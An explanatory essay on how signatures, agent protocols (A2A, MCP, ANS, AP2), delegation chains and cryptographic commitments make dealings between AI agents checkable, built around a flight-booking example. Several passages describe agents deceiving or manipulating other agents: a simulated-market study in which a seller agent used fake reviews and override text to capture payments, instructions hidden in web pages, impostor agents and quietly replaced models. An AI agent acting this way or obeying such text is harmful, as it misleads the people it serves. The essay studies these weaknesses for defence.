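# Communication protocols and ledgers as aids to trust between AI systems

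## The problem of trust between AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal, by sending messages, calling software tools or making payments. Agents of different principals now deal with one another directly. For example, one asks for a price, another quotes it, and a third may pass the request on to a supplier. People rely on what these agents report, mostly without having seen the exchange. Communication protocols (agreed rules for how programs write and exchange messages) and ledgers (shared records of entries in order) are ways to make such exchanges checkable. Engineers developed most of the underlying tools for web security, banking and digital money. How much trust in an agent these tools can replace depends on what one wants to know about a message.

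### A cheap flight that came back as business class

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, gives an example. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user receives a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. They want a refund but do not know whom to ask, because any of the three agents could be at fault.

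It is easy to fill in how this might have happened. The user's own agent may have left out the word "cheap". The agency's agent may have received a cheap quote and passed on a dearer one that paid a commission. The airline's agent may have quoted economy and issued business. Or economy was sold out, every agent reported that correctly, and none of them went back to the user to ask. If all the user has is three accounts written afterwards, these stories look much the same. Telling them apart means asking five different things about each message in the chain:

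1. **Who sent it?** The quote may have come from the airline's agent or from a program posing as it.
2. **Did anyone alter it?** It may have read "economy, refundable" when it left the airline.
3. **When did the sender send it, and to whom?** A quote made on Monday to a corporate customer is no offer to this user on Thursday.
4. **Is it true?** "No economy seats left" is a claim about the airline's inventory.
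5. **Will the sender keep a promise in it?** "Free cancellation within 24 hours" is about what the airline will do later.

Cryptography can directly show whether anyone changed a message and who sent it, though only in the sense of whose key signed it. If someone other than the sender keeps a record, cryptography also helps establish when the message was sent and to whom. It cannot by itself show whether a statement is true or whether the sender will keep a promise.

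### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from data of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same data always give the same hash, while changing a single digit of a quoted fare will almost certainly produce a different one. NIST, the US standards agency, calls a hash algorithm secure when it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. A hash alone is not evidence of where a quote came from, because anyone who alters the quote can compute a new hash for the altered version.

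The sender's software generates a key pair, which consists of two linked numbers: a secret key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it shares freely. Nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. To sign a message, the sender computes the message's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce a digital signature. Signing the hash takes less computation than signing the whole message because the hash is usually much shorter. The recipient can check the signature with only the message, the signature and the public key.

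RSA, one of the older signature methods still in wide use, signs messages using remainders, and the arithmetic can be done by hand if the numbers are tiny. For example, an airline's agent might have the public key (33, 3) and the secret key 7, and want to quote 140 euros.

1. *Hash.* As a toy hash, take the remainder when the price is divided by 33. Since 140 = 4 × 33 + 8, the hash is 8.
2. *Sign.* Raise the hash to the power of the secret key and take the remainder again: 8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves 2. The signature is 2.
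3. *Send.* The message "140 euros" goes out with the signature 2 attached.
4. *Check.* The agency's agent raises the signature to the power 3 from the public key: 2³ = 8. It also hashes the price it received and gets 8. The two agree, so it accepts the quote.

The method works because signing and checking together raise the hash to the power 7 × 3 = 21, and raising any number from 0 to 32 to the 21st power leaves that same number as the remainder. If someone changes the price to 540 euros on the way, the check fails because the hash of 540 is 12, while the signature still gives 8.

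The toy version has two weaknesses that real systems have to avoid. First, anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11 and work out the secret key from those factors in a minute. A real RSA key may use a number of 3,072 bits, more than 900 digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in practice on today's computers. Second, a price of 173 euros also leaves the remainder 8, so the airline's signature on 140 euros fits 173 euros equally well. NIST's condition about two messages with one hash is meant to prevent this. Real systems hash the entire offer, including the route, date, fare class and cancellation terms, and format the hash in a prescribed way before signing.

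According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signed data to a third party as evidence, and the signatory cannot easily disown it. This property, usually called non-repudiation, is not provided by an encrypted connection of the kind that protects web pages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends encrypted connections between agents to protect against eavesdropping and interception, and separate message signatures to prove who sent what. If the airline's agent quoted economy over an encrypted but unsigned connection, the agency can be certain of what it received but has no evidence to show a refund desk.

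### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature identifies the key that signed a message. If an agent sells tickets for an airline, somebody still has to vouch that the key belongs to the airline and that the airline authorised the agent to use it for selling tickets. Agent systems are still weak at establishing these facts. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, finds that the two dominant agent protocols specify how agents communicate but not who they are. A thief who copies a key can also produce valid signatures with it.

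A signature alone does not show whom a message was meant for or when it was signed. Anyone can copy a signed quote and present it later to someone else. The usual defence is to include the addressee, an expiry time and a serial number in the message before signing it. But the date in a signed message is only the signer's claim, and a signer can backdate it. A signer can also sign two incompatible messages, such as promises of the last economy seat to two agencies, and both signatures will pass every check. Digital money has the same problem. Omohundro (2014), in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a signature can guarantee that a coin's owner authorised a transfer but cannot prevent the owner from spending the coin twice. Detecting the second sale requires a record that both buyers can see, which is the main reason ledgers are relevant to trust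 between agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz make the same distinction for agents, separating whether a record is authentic from whether it existed as claimed.

A signature can verify even when the signed statement is false. An airline's agent, for example, can sign "no economy seats left" while forty seats are empty. This can happen even if the airline is honest, because text hidden in a web page or document can redirect an agent that has already passed its authorisation check. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its signatures cannot show that an output was harmless or stop an agent from producing it. They preserve evidence of which bytes the agent emitted and through which chain of delegation, so that investigators can use it later. A false statement that the airline cannot disown is much riskier for it than one it can deny, provided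 that someone eventually checks whether seats were available.

Promises raise a different difficulty, because more information may not help at all. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players already know everything about the game, so better communication doesn't change the outcome. A device that binds one player to cooperate if and only if the other does would change the outcome, because the other player's best reply is then to cooperate. Game theorists call this a commitment, but "binding promise" is the safer term here because cryptographers use "commitment" to mean a published value that fixes a hidden statement so that its author can reveal it later.

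The essay *Precommitments* argues that a promise must be believable to be useful. In its example, a traveller stranded in the desert offers a driver $1,000 on arrival in town. Once there, the traveller would gain nothing by paying, so a driver who can tell this from the traveller's face drives off. The essay adds that when nobody can read intentions, promises support cooperation only if breaking them has real consequences, such as a damaged reputation or a lawsuit. A signature on "free cancellation within 24 hours" can help the user win the lawsuit, but it does not ensure that the refund is paid.

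### Kernel and context

Recent writing on deals between people and AI systems distinguishes what checking can do from what it cannot. For example, a child wants a new video game and promises not to play it during exam week. The parent agrees, on condition that the game and the console stay in a time-locked safe that week. The parent checks that the safe locks, that the delay works and that the lock is not flimsy, and can then be fairly confident that the child will not open it early. Checking the safe does not stop the child from playing at a friend's house or buying another copy.

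The safe is the kernel of this arrangement, the part that the parent can inspect and test. The context is everything the parent must still take on trust to conclude from a closed safe that the child is not playing. After inspecting the safe, the parent relies on the lock and a guess about the friend's house, which requires much less trust than relying on the child's willpower.

The parent could instead install an app that sends an alert whenever someone starts the game. Unlike the safe, which prevents a breach, the app reports one after it happens, so it is only as useful as the parent's ability to respond. Signed quotes are like the app because they help the user find out afterwards which agent turned a cheap fare into an expensive one. A program that held back the user's payment until a ticket of the right class arrived would be closer to the safe, though it would still need a reliable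 way to check what had arrived.

In the flight case, the kernel is the signature algorithm and the software that runs it. The context includes who controls the airline's key, whether its agent read the fare correctly from the inventory, and whether "flexible" means the same thing to all three companies. People can usually test a kernel far more thoroughly than a context, but confidence in a kernel can still change. On 2 December 2026, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a joint statement by US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt newer algorithms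 quickly. US rules require high-value government systems to move to quantum-resistant signatures by 2031.

The replacements also rest on assumptions. One of the two quantum-resistant signature standards that the US government approved in August 2024 relies on a mathematical structure called a lattice. Anthropic published an AI-found attack on lattices days before the agencies' warning. It said the result lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices but has no practical consequence for present systems, and the official guidance left the lattice standards in place. Current signatures look adequate for a refund dispute that ends within weeks. But an old signature loses its force as evidence once someone can forge it, so anyone keeping records that must convince an arbitrator in ten years should plan to change algorithms.

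### Where the idea came from

One of the first proposals to apply ledgers to AI came in 2014, when Melanie Swan, a writer on blockchains, suggested that blockchains could help to bring about friendly AI. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers add to by agreement, without needing to trust one another, and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. In a text republished by the IEET, a technology think tank, Swan argued that any advanced AI would need to carry out transactions over networks to gain access to resources, prove its identity or trade. If the network executed transactions only for agents with a good reputation, malicious agents would get nothing done. Swan thought it would not matter if malicious agents posed as good ones, because the incentives would lead both to behave well.

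The proposal depends on two strong assumptions: that an AI system has no other way to get what it needs, and that its reputation reflects its benevolence. The second could fail because an agent could behave well for years and then defect once the stakes are high enough. Swan also described data on a blockchain as carrying a crowd's confirmation of their quality, which conflates two of the questions about the airline's message. Omohundro described Bitcoin more exactly that same year, as a system in which the participating computers agree on the order of transactions. They can agree on when an entry arrived even if the entry is false.

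Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, came to the subject through concern about AI safety. His usual example was a chess program that, with no ill intent, acquires the subgoal of breaking into other computers because more computing power wins more games. In 2014 he called smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move funds or change records when their conditions are met, a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints on AI systems. Early in 2015 he said in O'Reilly Radar's *Our future sits at the intersection of artificial intelligence and blockchain* that blockchain technologies showed the potential to regulate such systems. He also saw a weak point in how the contracts would get their facts. A farmer's insurance contract, for example, needs data on whether the harmful weather occurred, and Omohundro expected AI systems to translate sensor readings into terms the contract could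 use, so a scheme meant to constrain AI would also depend on it. By 2019, when Kristen Carlson took the ledger approach further, the idea had a wider following. Omohundro's version later moved towards hardware. *Provably safe systems* (2023), written with the physicist Max Tegmark, generalises smart contracts to secure devices that let a drone, a robot or a chip act only if the action complies with a formal specification.

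*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and colleagues, treats communication and commitment between agents as separate abilities that fail for different reasons. Unenforced talk works fairly well when interests largely coincide, but when they conflict, each side has a motive to deceive and reason to fear deception. Commitment fails when a party will later profit from breaking its word. The survey lists cryptography, trusted hardware and smart contracts as possible aids to both, along with older ones such as reputation, courts and trusted intermediaries. For example, a tamper-proof recording from a self-driving car's sensors could serve as evidence after an accident. The survey also warns that better cooperation can harm those left out of it, as when sellers collude on prices. If an airline's agent and a travel agency's agent could bind themselves to each other perfectly, they might use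 that ability to keep fares high for travellers.

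## Message formats, identity and delegated authority

Agents that exchange messages need to agree on what kind of message each one is. "No economy seats left" could be a report, a refusal or an opening move in a negotiation. Researchers in the 1990s tried to remove this ambiguity by giving every message an explicit type with a formal meaning. Today's protocols standardise delivery instead, and the recipient has to infer the type from the wording. This makes it more important to know which agent sent a message and what its principal authorised it to do.

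### Defining a message by what the sender believes

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research programme on sharing knowledge between programs. A KQML message states its type, its sender and recipient, the language of its content and the earlier message it answers. *A semantics approach for KQML* (Labrou and Finin, 1994) gives an example in which a genealogy program sends a database a "tell" message with the content that John is Alice's father. The types come from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats promising, ordering or informing as actions performed with words. Labrou and Finin defined "tell" as a statement by the sender that it believes the content, and they assumed that all agents are sincere to the best of their ability.

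A later standard, FIPA ACL, spelled out the conditions in logic. FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, allows agent *i* to send agent *j* an "inform" message with content φ only if

B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)

B*ᵢ*φ means that the sender, *i*, believes φ. The rest of the formula means that *i* does not already believe that *j* has a view on φ, whether firm (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). The sender must also intend *j* to come to believe φ.

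An airline's agent violates this rule if it sends "no economy seats left" while believing there are forty. An agency's agent also violates it by repeating an agreed price to close a deal when it believes the other side already knows the price. The first violation is serious and the second is harmless, but an outsider who sees only the messages cannot detect either. The standard acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but treats those cases as out of scope. This excludes much of what one would want a standard to cover when agents with different owners negotiate a fare.

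### Why outsiders cannot check beliefs

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could test whether a program follows a communication standard. Checking the format of its messages is trivial, but checking their meaning requires a way to identify FIPA-style beliefs and intentions in an arbitrary program, and nobody had one. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, went further, arguing that even someone who knows every detail of an agent's construction cannot uniquely determine what it believes.

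Wooldridge's own solution replaces belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation in which its internal state is the same as it is now. Suppose the airline's agent copied the seat inventory at 09:00 and stored "0 economy seats". A passenger may have cancelled at 09:05 without changing the agent's memory. The agent's state is the same whether there are no seats or one, so it does not know that there are none. It could still truthfully report that there were none at 09:00, if the copy was accurate.

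This gives the standard a testable meaning, but the tester needs the program and a model of its surroundings. An airline is unlikely to give these to every agency that wants a quote. The method suits a company testing its own agent better than a customer dealing with someone else's.

Singh instead defined a message by the public obligations it creates. In an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the person had in mind, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge. Singh calls these obligations "social commitments" and writes C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*) when *x* owes it to *y*, within a community *G*, that *p* holds. They are different from cryptographic commitments, and also from binding promises, because nothing in the definition enforces them. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh attaches three obligations to each message:

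| Message | About the facts | About the sender's mind | About the sender's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| inform: "no economy seats left" | There are none | It believes there are none | It has reason to know |
| promise: "free cancellation within 24 hours" | Cancelling in that time will cost nothing | It intends to honour this | It is able to honour this |

A request works differently because it is meant to bind the recipient. The sender vouches to the community that the recipient has already agreed to accept such requests. Without such an agreement, the recipient has no obligation until it accepts the request.

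An arbitrator can check the facts in the table against seat records and bank statements. Singh accepts that agents in an open system cannot safely determine each other's sincerity, but an arbitrator can usually settle a dispute about a refund without knowing whether the parties were sincere. Singh's approach seems the better basis for dealings between strangers, though it depends on a community whose members agree on what each message obliges them to do, and on someone who keeps the records.

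### What A2A and MCP carry

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared software downloads, GitHub stars and development activity as of 19 November 2026. It found that communication between agents had largely converged on Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, and access to tools on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. Identity and delegation had many competing approaches, none clearly dominant.

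In the flight case, an exchange under A2A between the user's agent and the booking agency's agent would go roughly as follows:

1. *Find the agent.* The user's agent downloads the Agent Card, a file that usually sits at a standard address on the agency's website. It lists the agent's name, provider, web address and skills, such as "search flights", and the kinds of login it accepts.
2. *Log in.* The user's agent obtains a credential of a kind that the card lists, for example an access token.
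3. *Send a message.* It sends "Lisbon to Vienna on 12 March, economy, refundable, under 200 euros". A message can contain text, files or structured data.
4. *Open a task.* The agency's agent can answer at once or open a task with its own number. The task then has a status such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "failed".
5. *Clarify.* If the only refundable fare is 210 euros, the agency's agent can set the status to "input required" and ask. The reply carries the same task number.
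6. *Deliver.* The agency's agent attaches the result, here a ticket, and sets the status to "completed".

A2A lets both sides match each reply to its request. But "completed" is the agency's own description of its work, and A2A has no label like KQML's "tell" or Singh's "promise" to show what a message is meant to do. A language model has to judge from the wording whether "we can hold this fare until Thursday" is an offer or a guess. Relying on English makes the protocol easy to adopt, since any two language models can read it, but companies then have to define obligations elsewhere, in contracts or in structured data whose meaning they have agreed on.

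MCP covers the connection between an agent and its tools. A tool server lists its tools, with a description of each and its required inputs. The model chooses a tool, and the application calls it and returns the result to the model. The airline's agent might use MCP to query the seat inventory before it answers the agency over A2A. The agency sees the answer but not the query, so it cannot tell whether the agent looked anything up. MCP has moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation.

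### An Agent Card is a claim about oneself

An agent's developer writes its Agent Card. Nothing in the file format prevents a fraudster from publishing a card that reads "official booking agent of the airline" and lists skills that the agent lacks.

A2A lets developers sign their cards, so the user's agent can detect changes to a card it gets through a directory or marketplace. A signed card may still contain false claims, and someone has to establish whose key signed it.

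*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack on a company's payment agent, which has orders to send $50,000 to the agent that handles a supplier's invoices. The attacker has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's and obtained a valid web certificate for it. The most common type of certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain, so the payment agent cannot tell the impostor from the supplier.

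*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested how readily language-model agents believe what other agents write about themselves. In its simulated market, customers' agents exchanged messages with businesses' agents and then paid one of them. The main runs had 100 customers and 300 businesses. In a separate test of manipulation, a restaurant's agent used invented awards, made-up reviews, alarming claims about rivals, or text designed to override the customer agent's instructions.

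The results depended heavily on the model. None of the tactics changed the choices of agents running Claude Sonnet 4, and only the strongest override text changed those of agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents running GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b sent all of their payments to the manipulator when it used override text. With the last two models, invented credentials and reviews alone increased the manipulator's payments. Newer models may well do better, and a simulated restaurant market cannot show how common fraud would be in real ones. Still, a seller cannot know which model its rivals' customers use, and a customer's agent that resists invented awards cannot recognise genuine ones unless someone else vouches for them.

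### Checking an agent's identity step by step

The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names such as example.com. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the project in June, with backers including Cloudflare, Salesforce and Cisco. The draft by Courtney and colleagues expired on 15 October 2026, and the project still describes its published specifications as drafts under active development.

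To register, the agency applies to a registration authority, which gives it a value to publish in its DNS records or on its website. Only someone who controls the domain can publish it there. The agency then receives two certificates, signed statements that tie a public key to a name. One covers the domain, say booking.agency.example. The other covers a particular version of the agent, under a name such as ans://v1.0.0.booking.agency.example. The authority enters the registration in an append-only log, which issues a receipt.

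When the user's agent later contacts the agency's agent, it can make four checks:

1. *Domain name.* It confirms that it is connecting to booking.agency.example, the name it was looking for. DNS records under that name point to the agent's entry in the log.
2. *Certificate.* It checks that a recognised certificate authority signed the certificate for this domain. It can also compare the certificate's hash with one that the agency published in DNS, so that a fraudulent certificate alone is not enough.
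3. *Registration receipt.* It checks that the log contains the registration, that the entry lists the same certificate and that the registration is current. *ans-verify 0.1.3*, a software library for ANS, first checks a signed status token for its expiry date and the agent's status, then matches the certificate, then verifies the receipt.
4. *Possession of the key.* Anyone can copy a certificate. While the two agents set up an encrypted connection, the agency's agent therefore has to sign fresh data with the matching secret key. The user's agent can prove its own identity in the same way, using its version certificate.

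Courtney and colleagues call the certificate check Bronze. Adding the DNS comparison makes it Silver, and adding the log as well makes it Gold. The tier describes what the client checked, so two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent. If the log is unreachable, the client falls back to Silver and records the downgrade.

An impostor can pass all of these checks under its own name. The owner of a look-alike domain controls that domain, so it can register an agent there and earn a Gold check. ANS makes the impostor traceable and stops it from using the supplier's name, but the payment agent has to know in advance which name is right. An optional field for a Legal Entity Identifier, a registration number for companies, partly solves this problem.

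*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that no mechanism can entirely close the gap between obtaining a stranger's key and knowing which organisation it belongs to. Technical methods can obtain the key, but tying it to a real organisation for the first time takes some act of trust. Later dealings can build on that trust, even when the organisation changes its keys.

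Some promotional descriptions of ANS claim more than the draft supports. The Linux Foundation's announcement says users can verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remains unchanged. Sine (2026), an executive of the domain registrar GoDaddy, a contributor to ANS, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that businesses can verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. In the draft, however, the operator declares the version, and checking the running program is future work. As for permissions, the project's own page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, says that applications still decide what a peer may do.

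### Passing on authority without enlarging it

The airline in the flight case has to decide whether to sell a ticket to an agent it has never dealt with, acting for an agency that acts for a user. The agent's name is not enough to decide this. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, the most downloaded identity tool in Edwards's comparison, shows which agent is making a request but not whom it acts for or what they authorised.

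Reece sets out requirements for a delegation chain that could answer these questions. The central one is that each step may only narrow the authority that the previous step conveyed, and that a stranger can verify this from the chain itself. Suppose the agency uses a separate ticketing agent, so that three agents stand between the user and the airline:

| Signed by | Gives authority to | Price limit | Class | Valid until |
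|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | User's agent | €300 | Economy or premium economy | Friday 18:00 |
| User's agent | Agency's agent | €200 | Economy | Thursday 18:00 |
| Agency's agent | Ticketing agent | €180 | Economy | Thursday 12:00 |

On Wednesday the ticketing agent asks the airline for an economy ticket at €170 and attaches the chain. The airline's software then works through it:

1. It checks the user's signature on the first link with a key it has reason to trust.
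2. It checks that the agent named in each link is the one that signed the next.
3. It compares the limits. 180 is no more than 200, and 200 no more than 300. The classes and the deadlines also only narrow.
4. It checks that every link names the same user as principal.
5. It has the ticketing agent sign fresh data, so that a thief who copied the chain cannot use it.
6. It looks for the links in a list of cancelled authorities.
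7. It compares the request with the last link: economy, €170, Wednesday.

A request for a business-class ticket would fail at the last step. If the agency's agent had written €250 into its link, its signature would be valid but the chain would fail at the third step. The airline does not need to know the agency or ask the user's agent anything. Reece also wants the airline to check that the user is entitled to what is requested. For example, an agent that may change its user's bookings should not be able to change another passenger's booking.

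Making each delegation smaller than the one before it does not limit total spending. If the agency's agent has authority to spend €200, it could authorise each of three ticketing agents to spend €180, and together they could spend €540. Preventing this requires either authority that works only once or a shared count of what the agents have already spent. A shared count is hard to keep if each seller checks delegation chains on its own.

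Cancelling authority raises a similar difficulty. Reece wants the airline to decide without contacting the user's side at the moment of sale, because such calls are slow, can fail and reveal where the user is shopping. But if the airline downloads the list of cancelled authorities every ten minutes, an agent can keep buying for up to ten minutes after the user withdraws permission. Reece proposes setting a maximum age for the list and refusing requests once it is older than that.

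A valid chain also does not prevent two kinds of misuse. An agent can misuse authority that it legitimately holds, for instance after someone has planted instructions in a web page it reads. It can also bypass the chain. If the agency's agent has the user's airline password, it can log in as the user and spend more than the chain's €200 limit. A company that adopts delegation chains should therefore remove its agents' access to stored passwords and open sessions. According to Reece, no widely deployed system yet lets one organisation verify a chain of this kind from another without contacting that organisation.

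### Payment mandates

The best-known application of signed authority is in payments. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than sixty companies. The protocol is built around the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

In the first version, if the user is present, the seller signs a cart listing the items and price, and the user approves and signs that exact cart. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance, for example for an economy ticket from Lisbon to Vienna under €200. The agent may later buy anything that fits the mandate. The bank or card network also receives a separate mandate showing that an agent took part in the purchase.

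Mandates would have helped the user with the unwanted business-class ticket. If the intent mandate specifies economy and the signed cart specifies business, the two documents show that the purchase exceeded the user's authority. If the user signed the business-class cart, the agency has a good defence. An instruction to buy a "cheap" ticket gives no protection until someone turns it into a price limit. Even then, if the agent proposes a limit of €2,000 and the user approves it without reading, the mandate is valid.

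Reece discusses this weakness in human approvals generally. Evidence of approval can be tied to one purchase and made to work only once, but it shows what the system committed to presenting, which may differ from what the person noticed or understood. Approval screens therefore matter as much as signatures, and a user who has to approve twenty carts a day will probably read few of them.

None of this requires a blockchain, since AP2 works with ordinary payment cards. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that supporters of cryptocurrency for agent payments have shown that it is feasible, and now need to show with numbers that it is better than centralised alternatives.

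### What a key identifies when the agent changes

It is usually clear who is behind a key held by a person or company. This is less clear for an agent, because it can be copied in seconds, switched to a different model or transferred to a new owner while keeping the same key.

Copies are the simplest case. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at a November meeting of the IETF discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. If fifty copies of the agency's agent share a key, the airline cannot tell which of them accepted a fare, and two copies can accept incompatible offers even when both are working correctly. If each copy has its own key, with a link in the delegation chain from the agency, the airline can tell the copies apart and the agency can shut one down without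 stopping the rest. The same arrangement works for a subagent that an agent creates to do part of a task.

A replaced model is harder to notice. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate stays valid and the address still works, but the supplier no longer runs the audited program. Their draft requires a new version number and certificate for every change to the software, so a quiet update breaks the rules, but this requirement does not reveal the breach. The monitors in ANS compare DNS records and published descriptions with the log, so they would miss a new model behind an unchanged description. Attestation addresses this more directly because it can provide evidence of which program ran.

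ANS ties an agent's track record to its domain, so a new version inherits the record of the old one. This is sensible for small fixes, but when the model is replaced, a good record earned with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. The same problem arises with ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

In Sine's example, a company uses an AI procurement agent to compare suppliers, and one of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The ANS draft has some defences against this. The registration authority checks control of the domain again at each renewal and new version, monitors look for changes in the domain's registered owner, and a registration by a new provider forces the authority to revoke the old one. These can catch the transfer of a domain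 from one company to another. But the domain, the registered owner and the Legal Entity Identifier can all stay the same if the supplier buys the whole company that runs the agent. A customer worried about this needs a contract that requires notice of a change of ownership.

### The privacy objection

Measures that make agents easier to hold to account can also make their users easier to track. Flanagan points out that a website can already learn that someone looked at several airlines. An agent's request may reveal much more, such as that the user needs a particular seat because of a medical condition, cannot pay above a certain price and is travelling to a job interview their employer must not find out about. If the same identifier appears in the records of airlines, pharmacies and landlords, anyone who combines those records can reconstruct much of the user's life.

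Checking authority often does not require knowing who gave it. Flanagan notes that a service can confirm that an agent may perform an action without learning who is behind it, and can recognise a program as an agent without identifying its user. A seller of museum tickets mainly needs to know that someone has authorised the payment. Reece's preference for checks that do not call back to the user's provider also helps, because the provider then does not learn of every purchase.

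The reply is only partly convincing, because a delegation chain must carry a constant reference to the principal, or intermediaries could swap one customer for another. That reference could be a pseudonym that differs from seller to seller. The user's provider would hold the link to the real person and disclose it only in a dispute. An airline needs the passenger's name anyway, but not the price ceiling or the reason for the trip. The agency's agent could send "economy, 12 March, aisle seat" and withhold the rest, though that depends on a language model leaving out details that would help it find a better match.

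## Cryptographic commitments

An agent that withholds a detail, such as the highest price its principal will pay, can change it later without anyone noticing. A cryptographic commitment prevents this without revealing the detail, much like handing over a note in a locked box and keeping the key. The agent publishes a short value that fixes the detail now, and reveals the detail itself later.

### Sealing and opening a bid

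Suppose an airline offers ten unsold seats to whichever of two travel agencies bids more, in whole euros up to 10,000. The agencies' agents, A and B, send their bids to each other as well as to the airline so that everyone can check the result. If A sends "4,200" first, B can answer "4,201". Commitments remove the advantage of going second:

1. *Choose.* A settles on its bid, *m* = 4,200, and draws a random number *r* of 128 bits.
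2. *Commit.* A computes *c* = H(*m*, *r*), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then signs *c* and sends it. B does the same with its own bid of 3,900 and its own random number.
3. *Wait.* Neither agent reveals anything until both commitments have arrived.
4. *Open.* Each agent sends its *m* and *r*.
5. *Check.* Each agent recomputes the hash from the numbers it received and compares the result with the other's *c*. Both match, and A wins.

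A commitment is hiding if nobody can feasibly learn *m* from *c*. It is binding if the sender cannot feasibly find a different *m* and some *r* that give the same *c*. Secure hash functions make commitments binding because it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, and A would need two such inputs to open *c* as both 4,200 and 3,901.

Hiding depends on *r*. Without it, B could use a laptop to hash every price from 1 to 10,000 and see which one gives *c*, all in well under a second. With *r*, B would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ random numbers, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, for each price. A billion machines computing a trillion hashes a second each would need roughly ten billion years for a single price.

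This only works if *r* is unpredictable and new each time. If A uses the same *r* in two auctions, opening the first bid reveals the *r* that protects the second. A language model should get *r* from the operating system's random number generator, because the "random" numbers that models make up follow patterns.

Careless formatting can undo the binding. If the software writes *m* and *r* one after the other and lets *r* vary in length, the price 42 followed by 0071 and the price 420 followed by 071 produce the same string. An agent can then open the same *c* as either price, even if the hash function is perfect. Giving each field a fixed length prevents this. B could also submit A's *c* as its own, wait for A to open it and then repeat A's numbers, which forces a tie. To prevent that, each agent includes its name and the auction's number in the data it hashes.

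Commitments can also make it harder for an auctioneer to cheat. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, discuss auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who sees bids of 4,200 and 3,900 euros can invent one of 4,199 and collect 299 euros more. If all commitments must arrive before anyone reveals a bid, the auctioneer has to choose the fake bid without seeing the real ones.

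Commitments prevent a sender from changing a statement, but they do not force the sender to reveal it. The auctioneer could still submit a hundred fake commitments at different prices and open only the most profitable one. A bidder can do the same by committing to 3,000, 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500 under four names, waiting for its rival to open at 3,900, and opening only the 4,000. An agent that commits to ten different forecasts and later opens only the correct one will look like a good forecaster.

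### Flipping a coin by message

The refusal to open is easiest to study in a coin flip. In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum asked how two people could flip a coin by telephone. They have just divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. Blum's own solution used a problem related to factoring, but any commitment will do. If A and B have tied at 4,200 euros, they can settle it like this:

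1. A picks a bit *a*, either 0 or 1, at random and sends the commitment H(*a*, *r*).
2. B picks a bit *b* at random and sends it openly.
3. A opens its commitment.
4. If the bits are equal, A gets the seats. If they differ, B does.

B cannot control the result because it does not know *a* when it chooses *b*, and A cannot because it fixed *a* before seeing *b*. The flip is fair as long as at least one of them chooses at random.

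However, A knows the result as soon as *b* arrives, while B has to wait. If A has lost, it can go silent and blame the connection. If the two then flip again, A's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and further refusals would raise it more. B could insist that silence counts as a loss, which would remove A's motive. But A would then lose the seats whenever its connection really failed, and B could pretend that the opening never arrived. The rule also works only if everyone knows which result A wants. If the coin decides which transactions an auditor will inspect, the others may not know what the silent party was trying to avoid.

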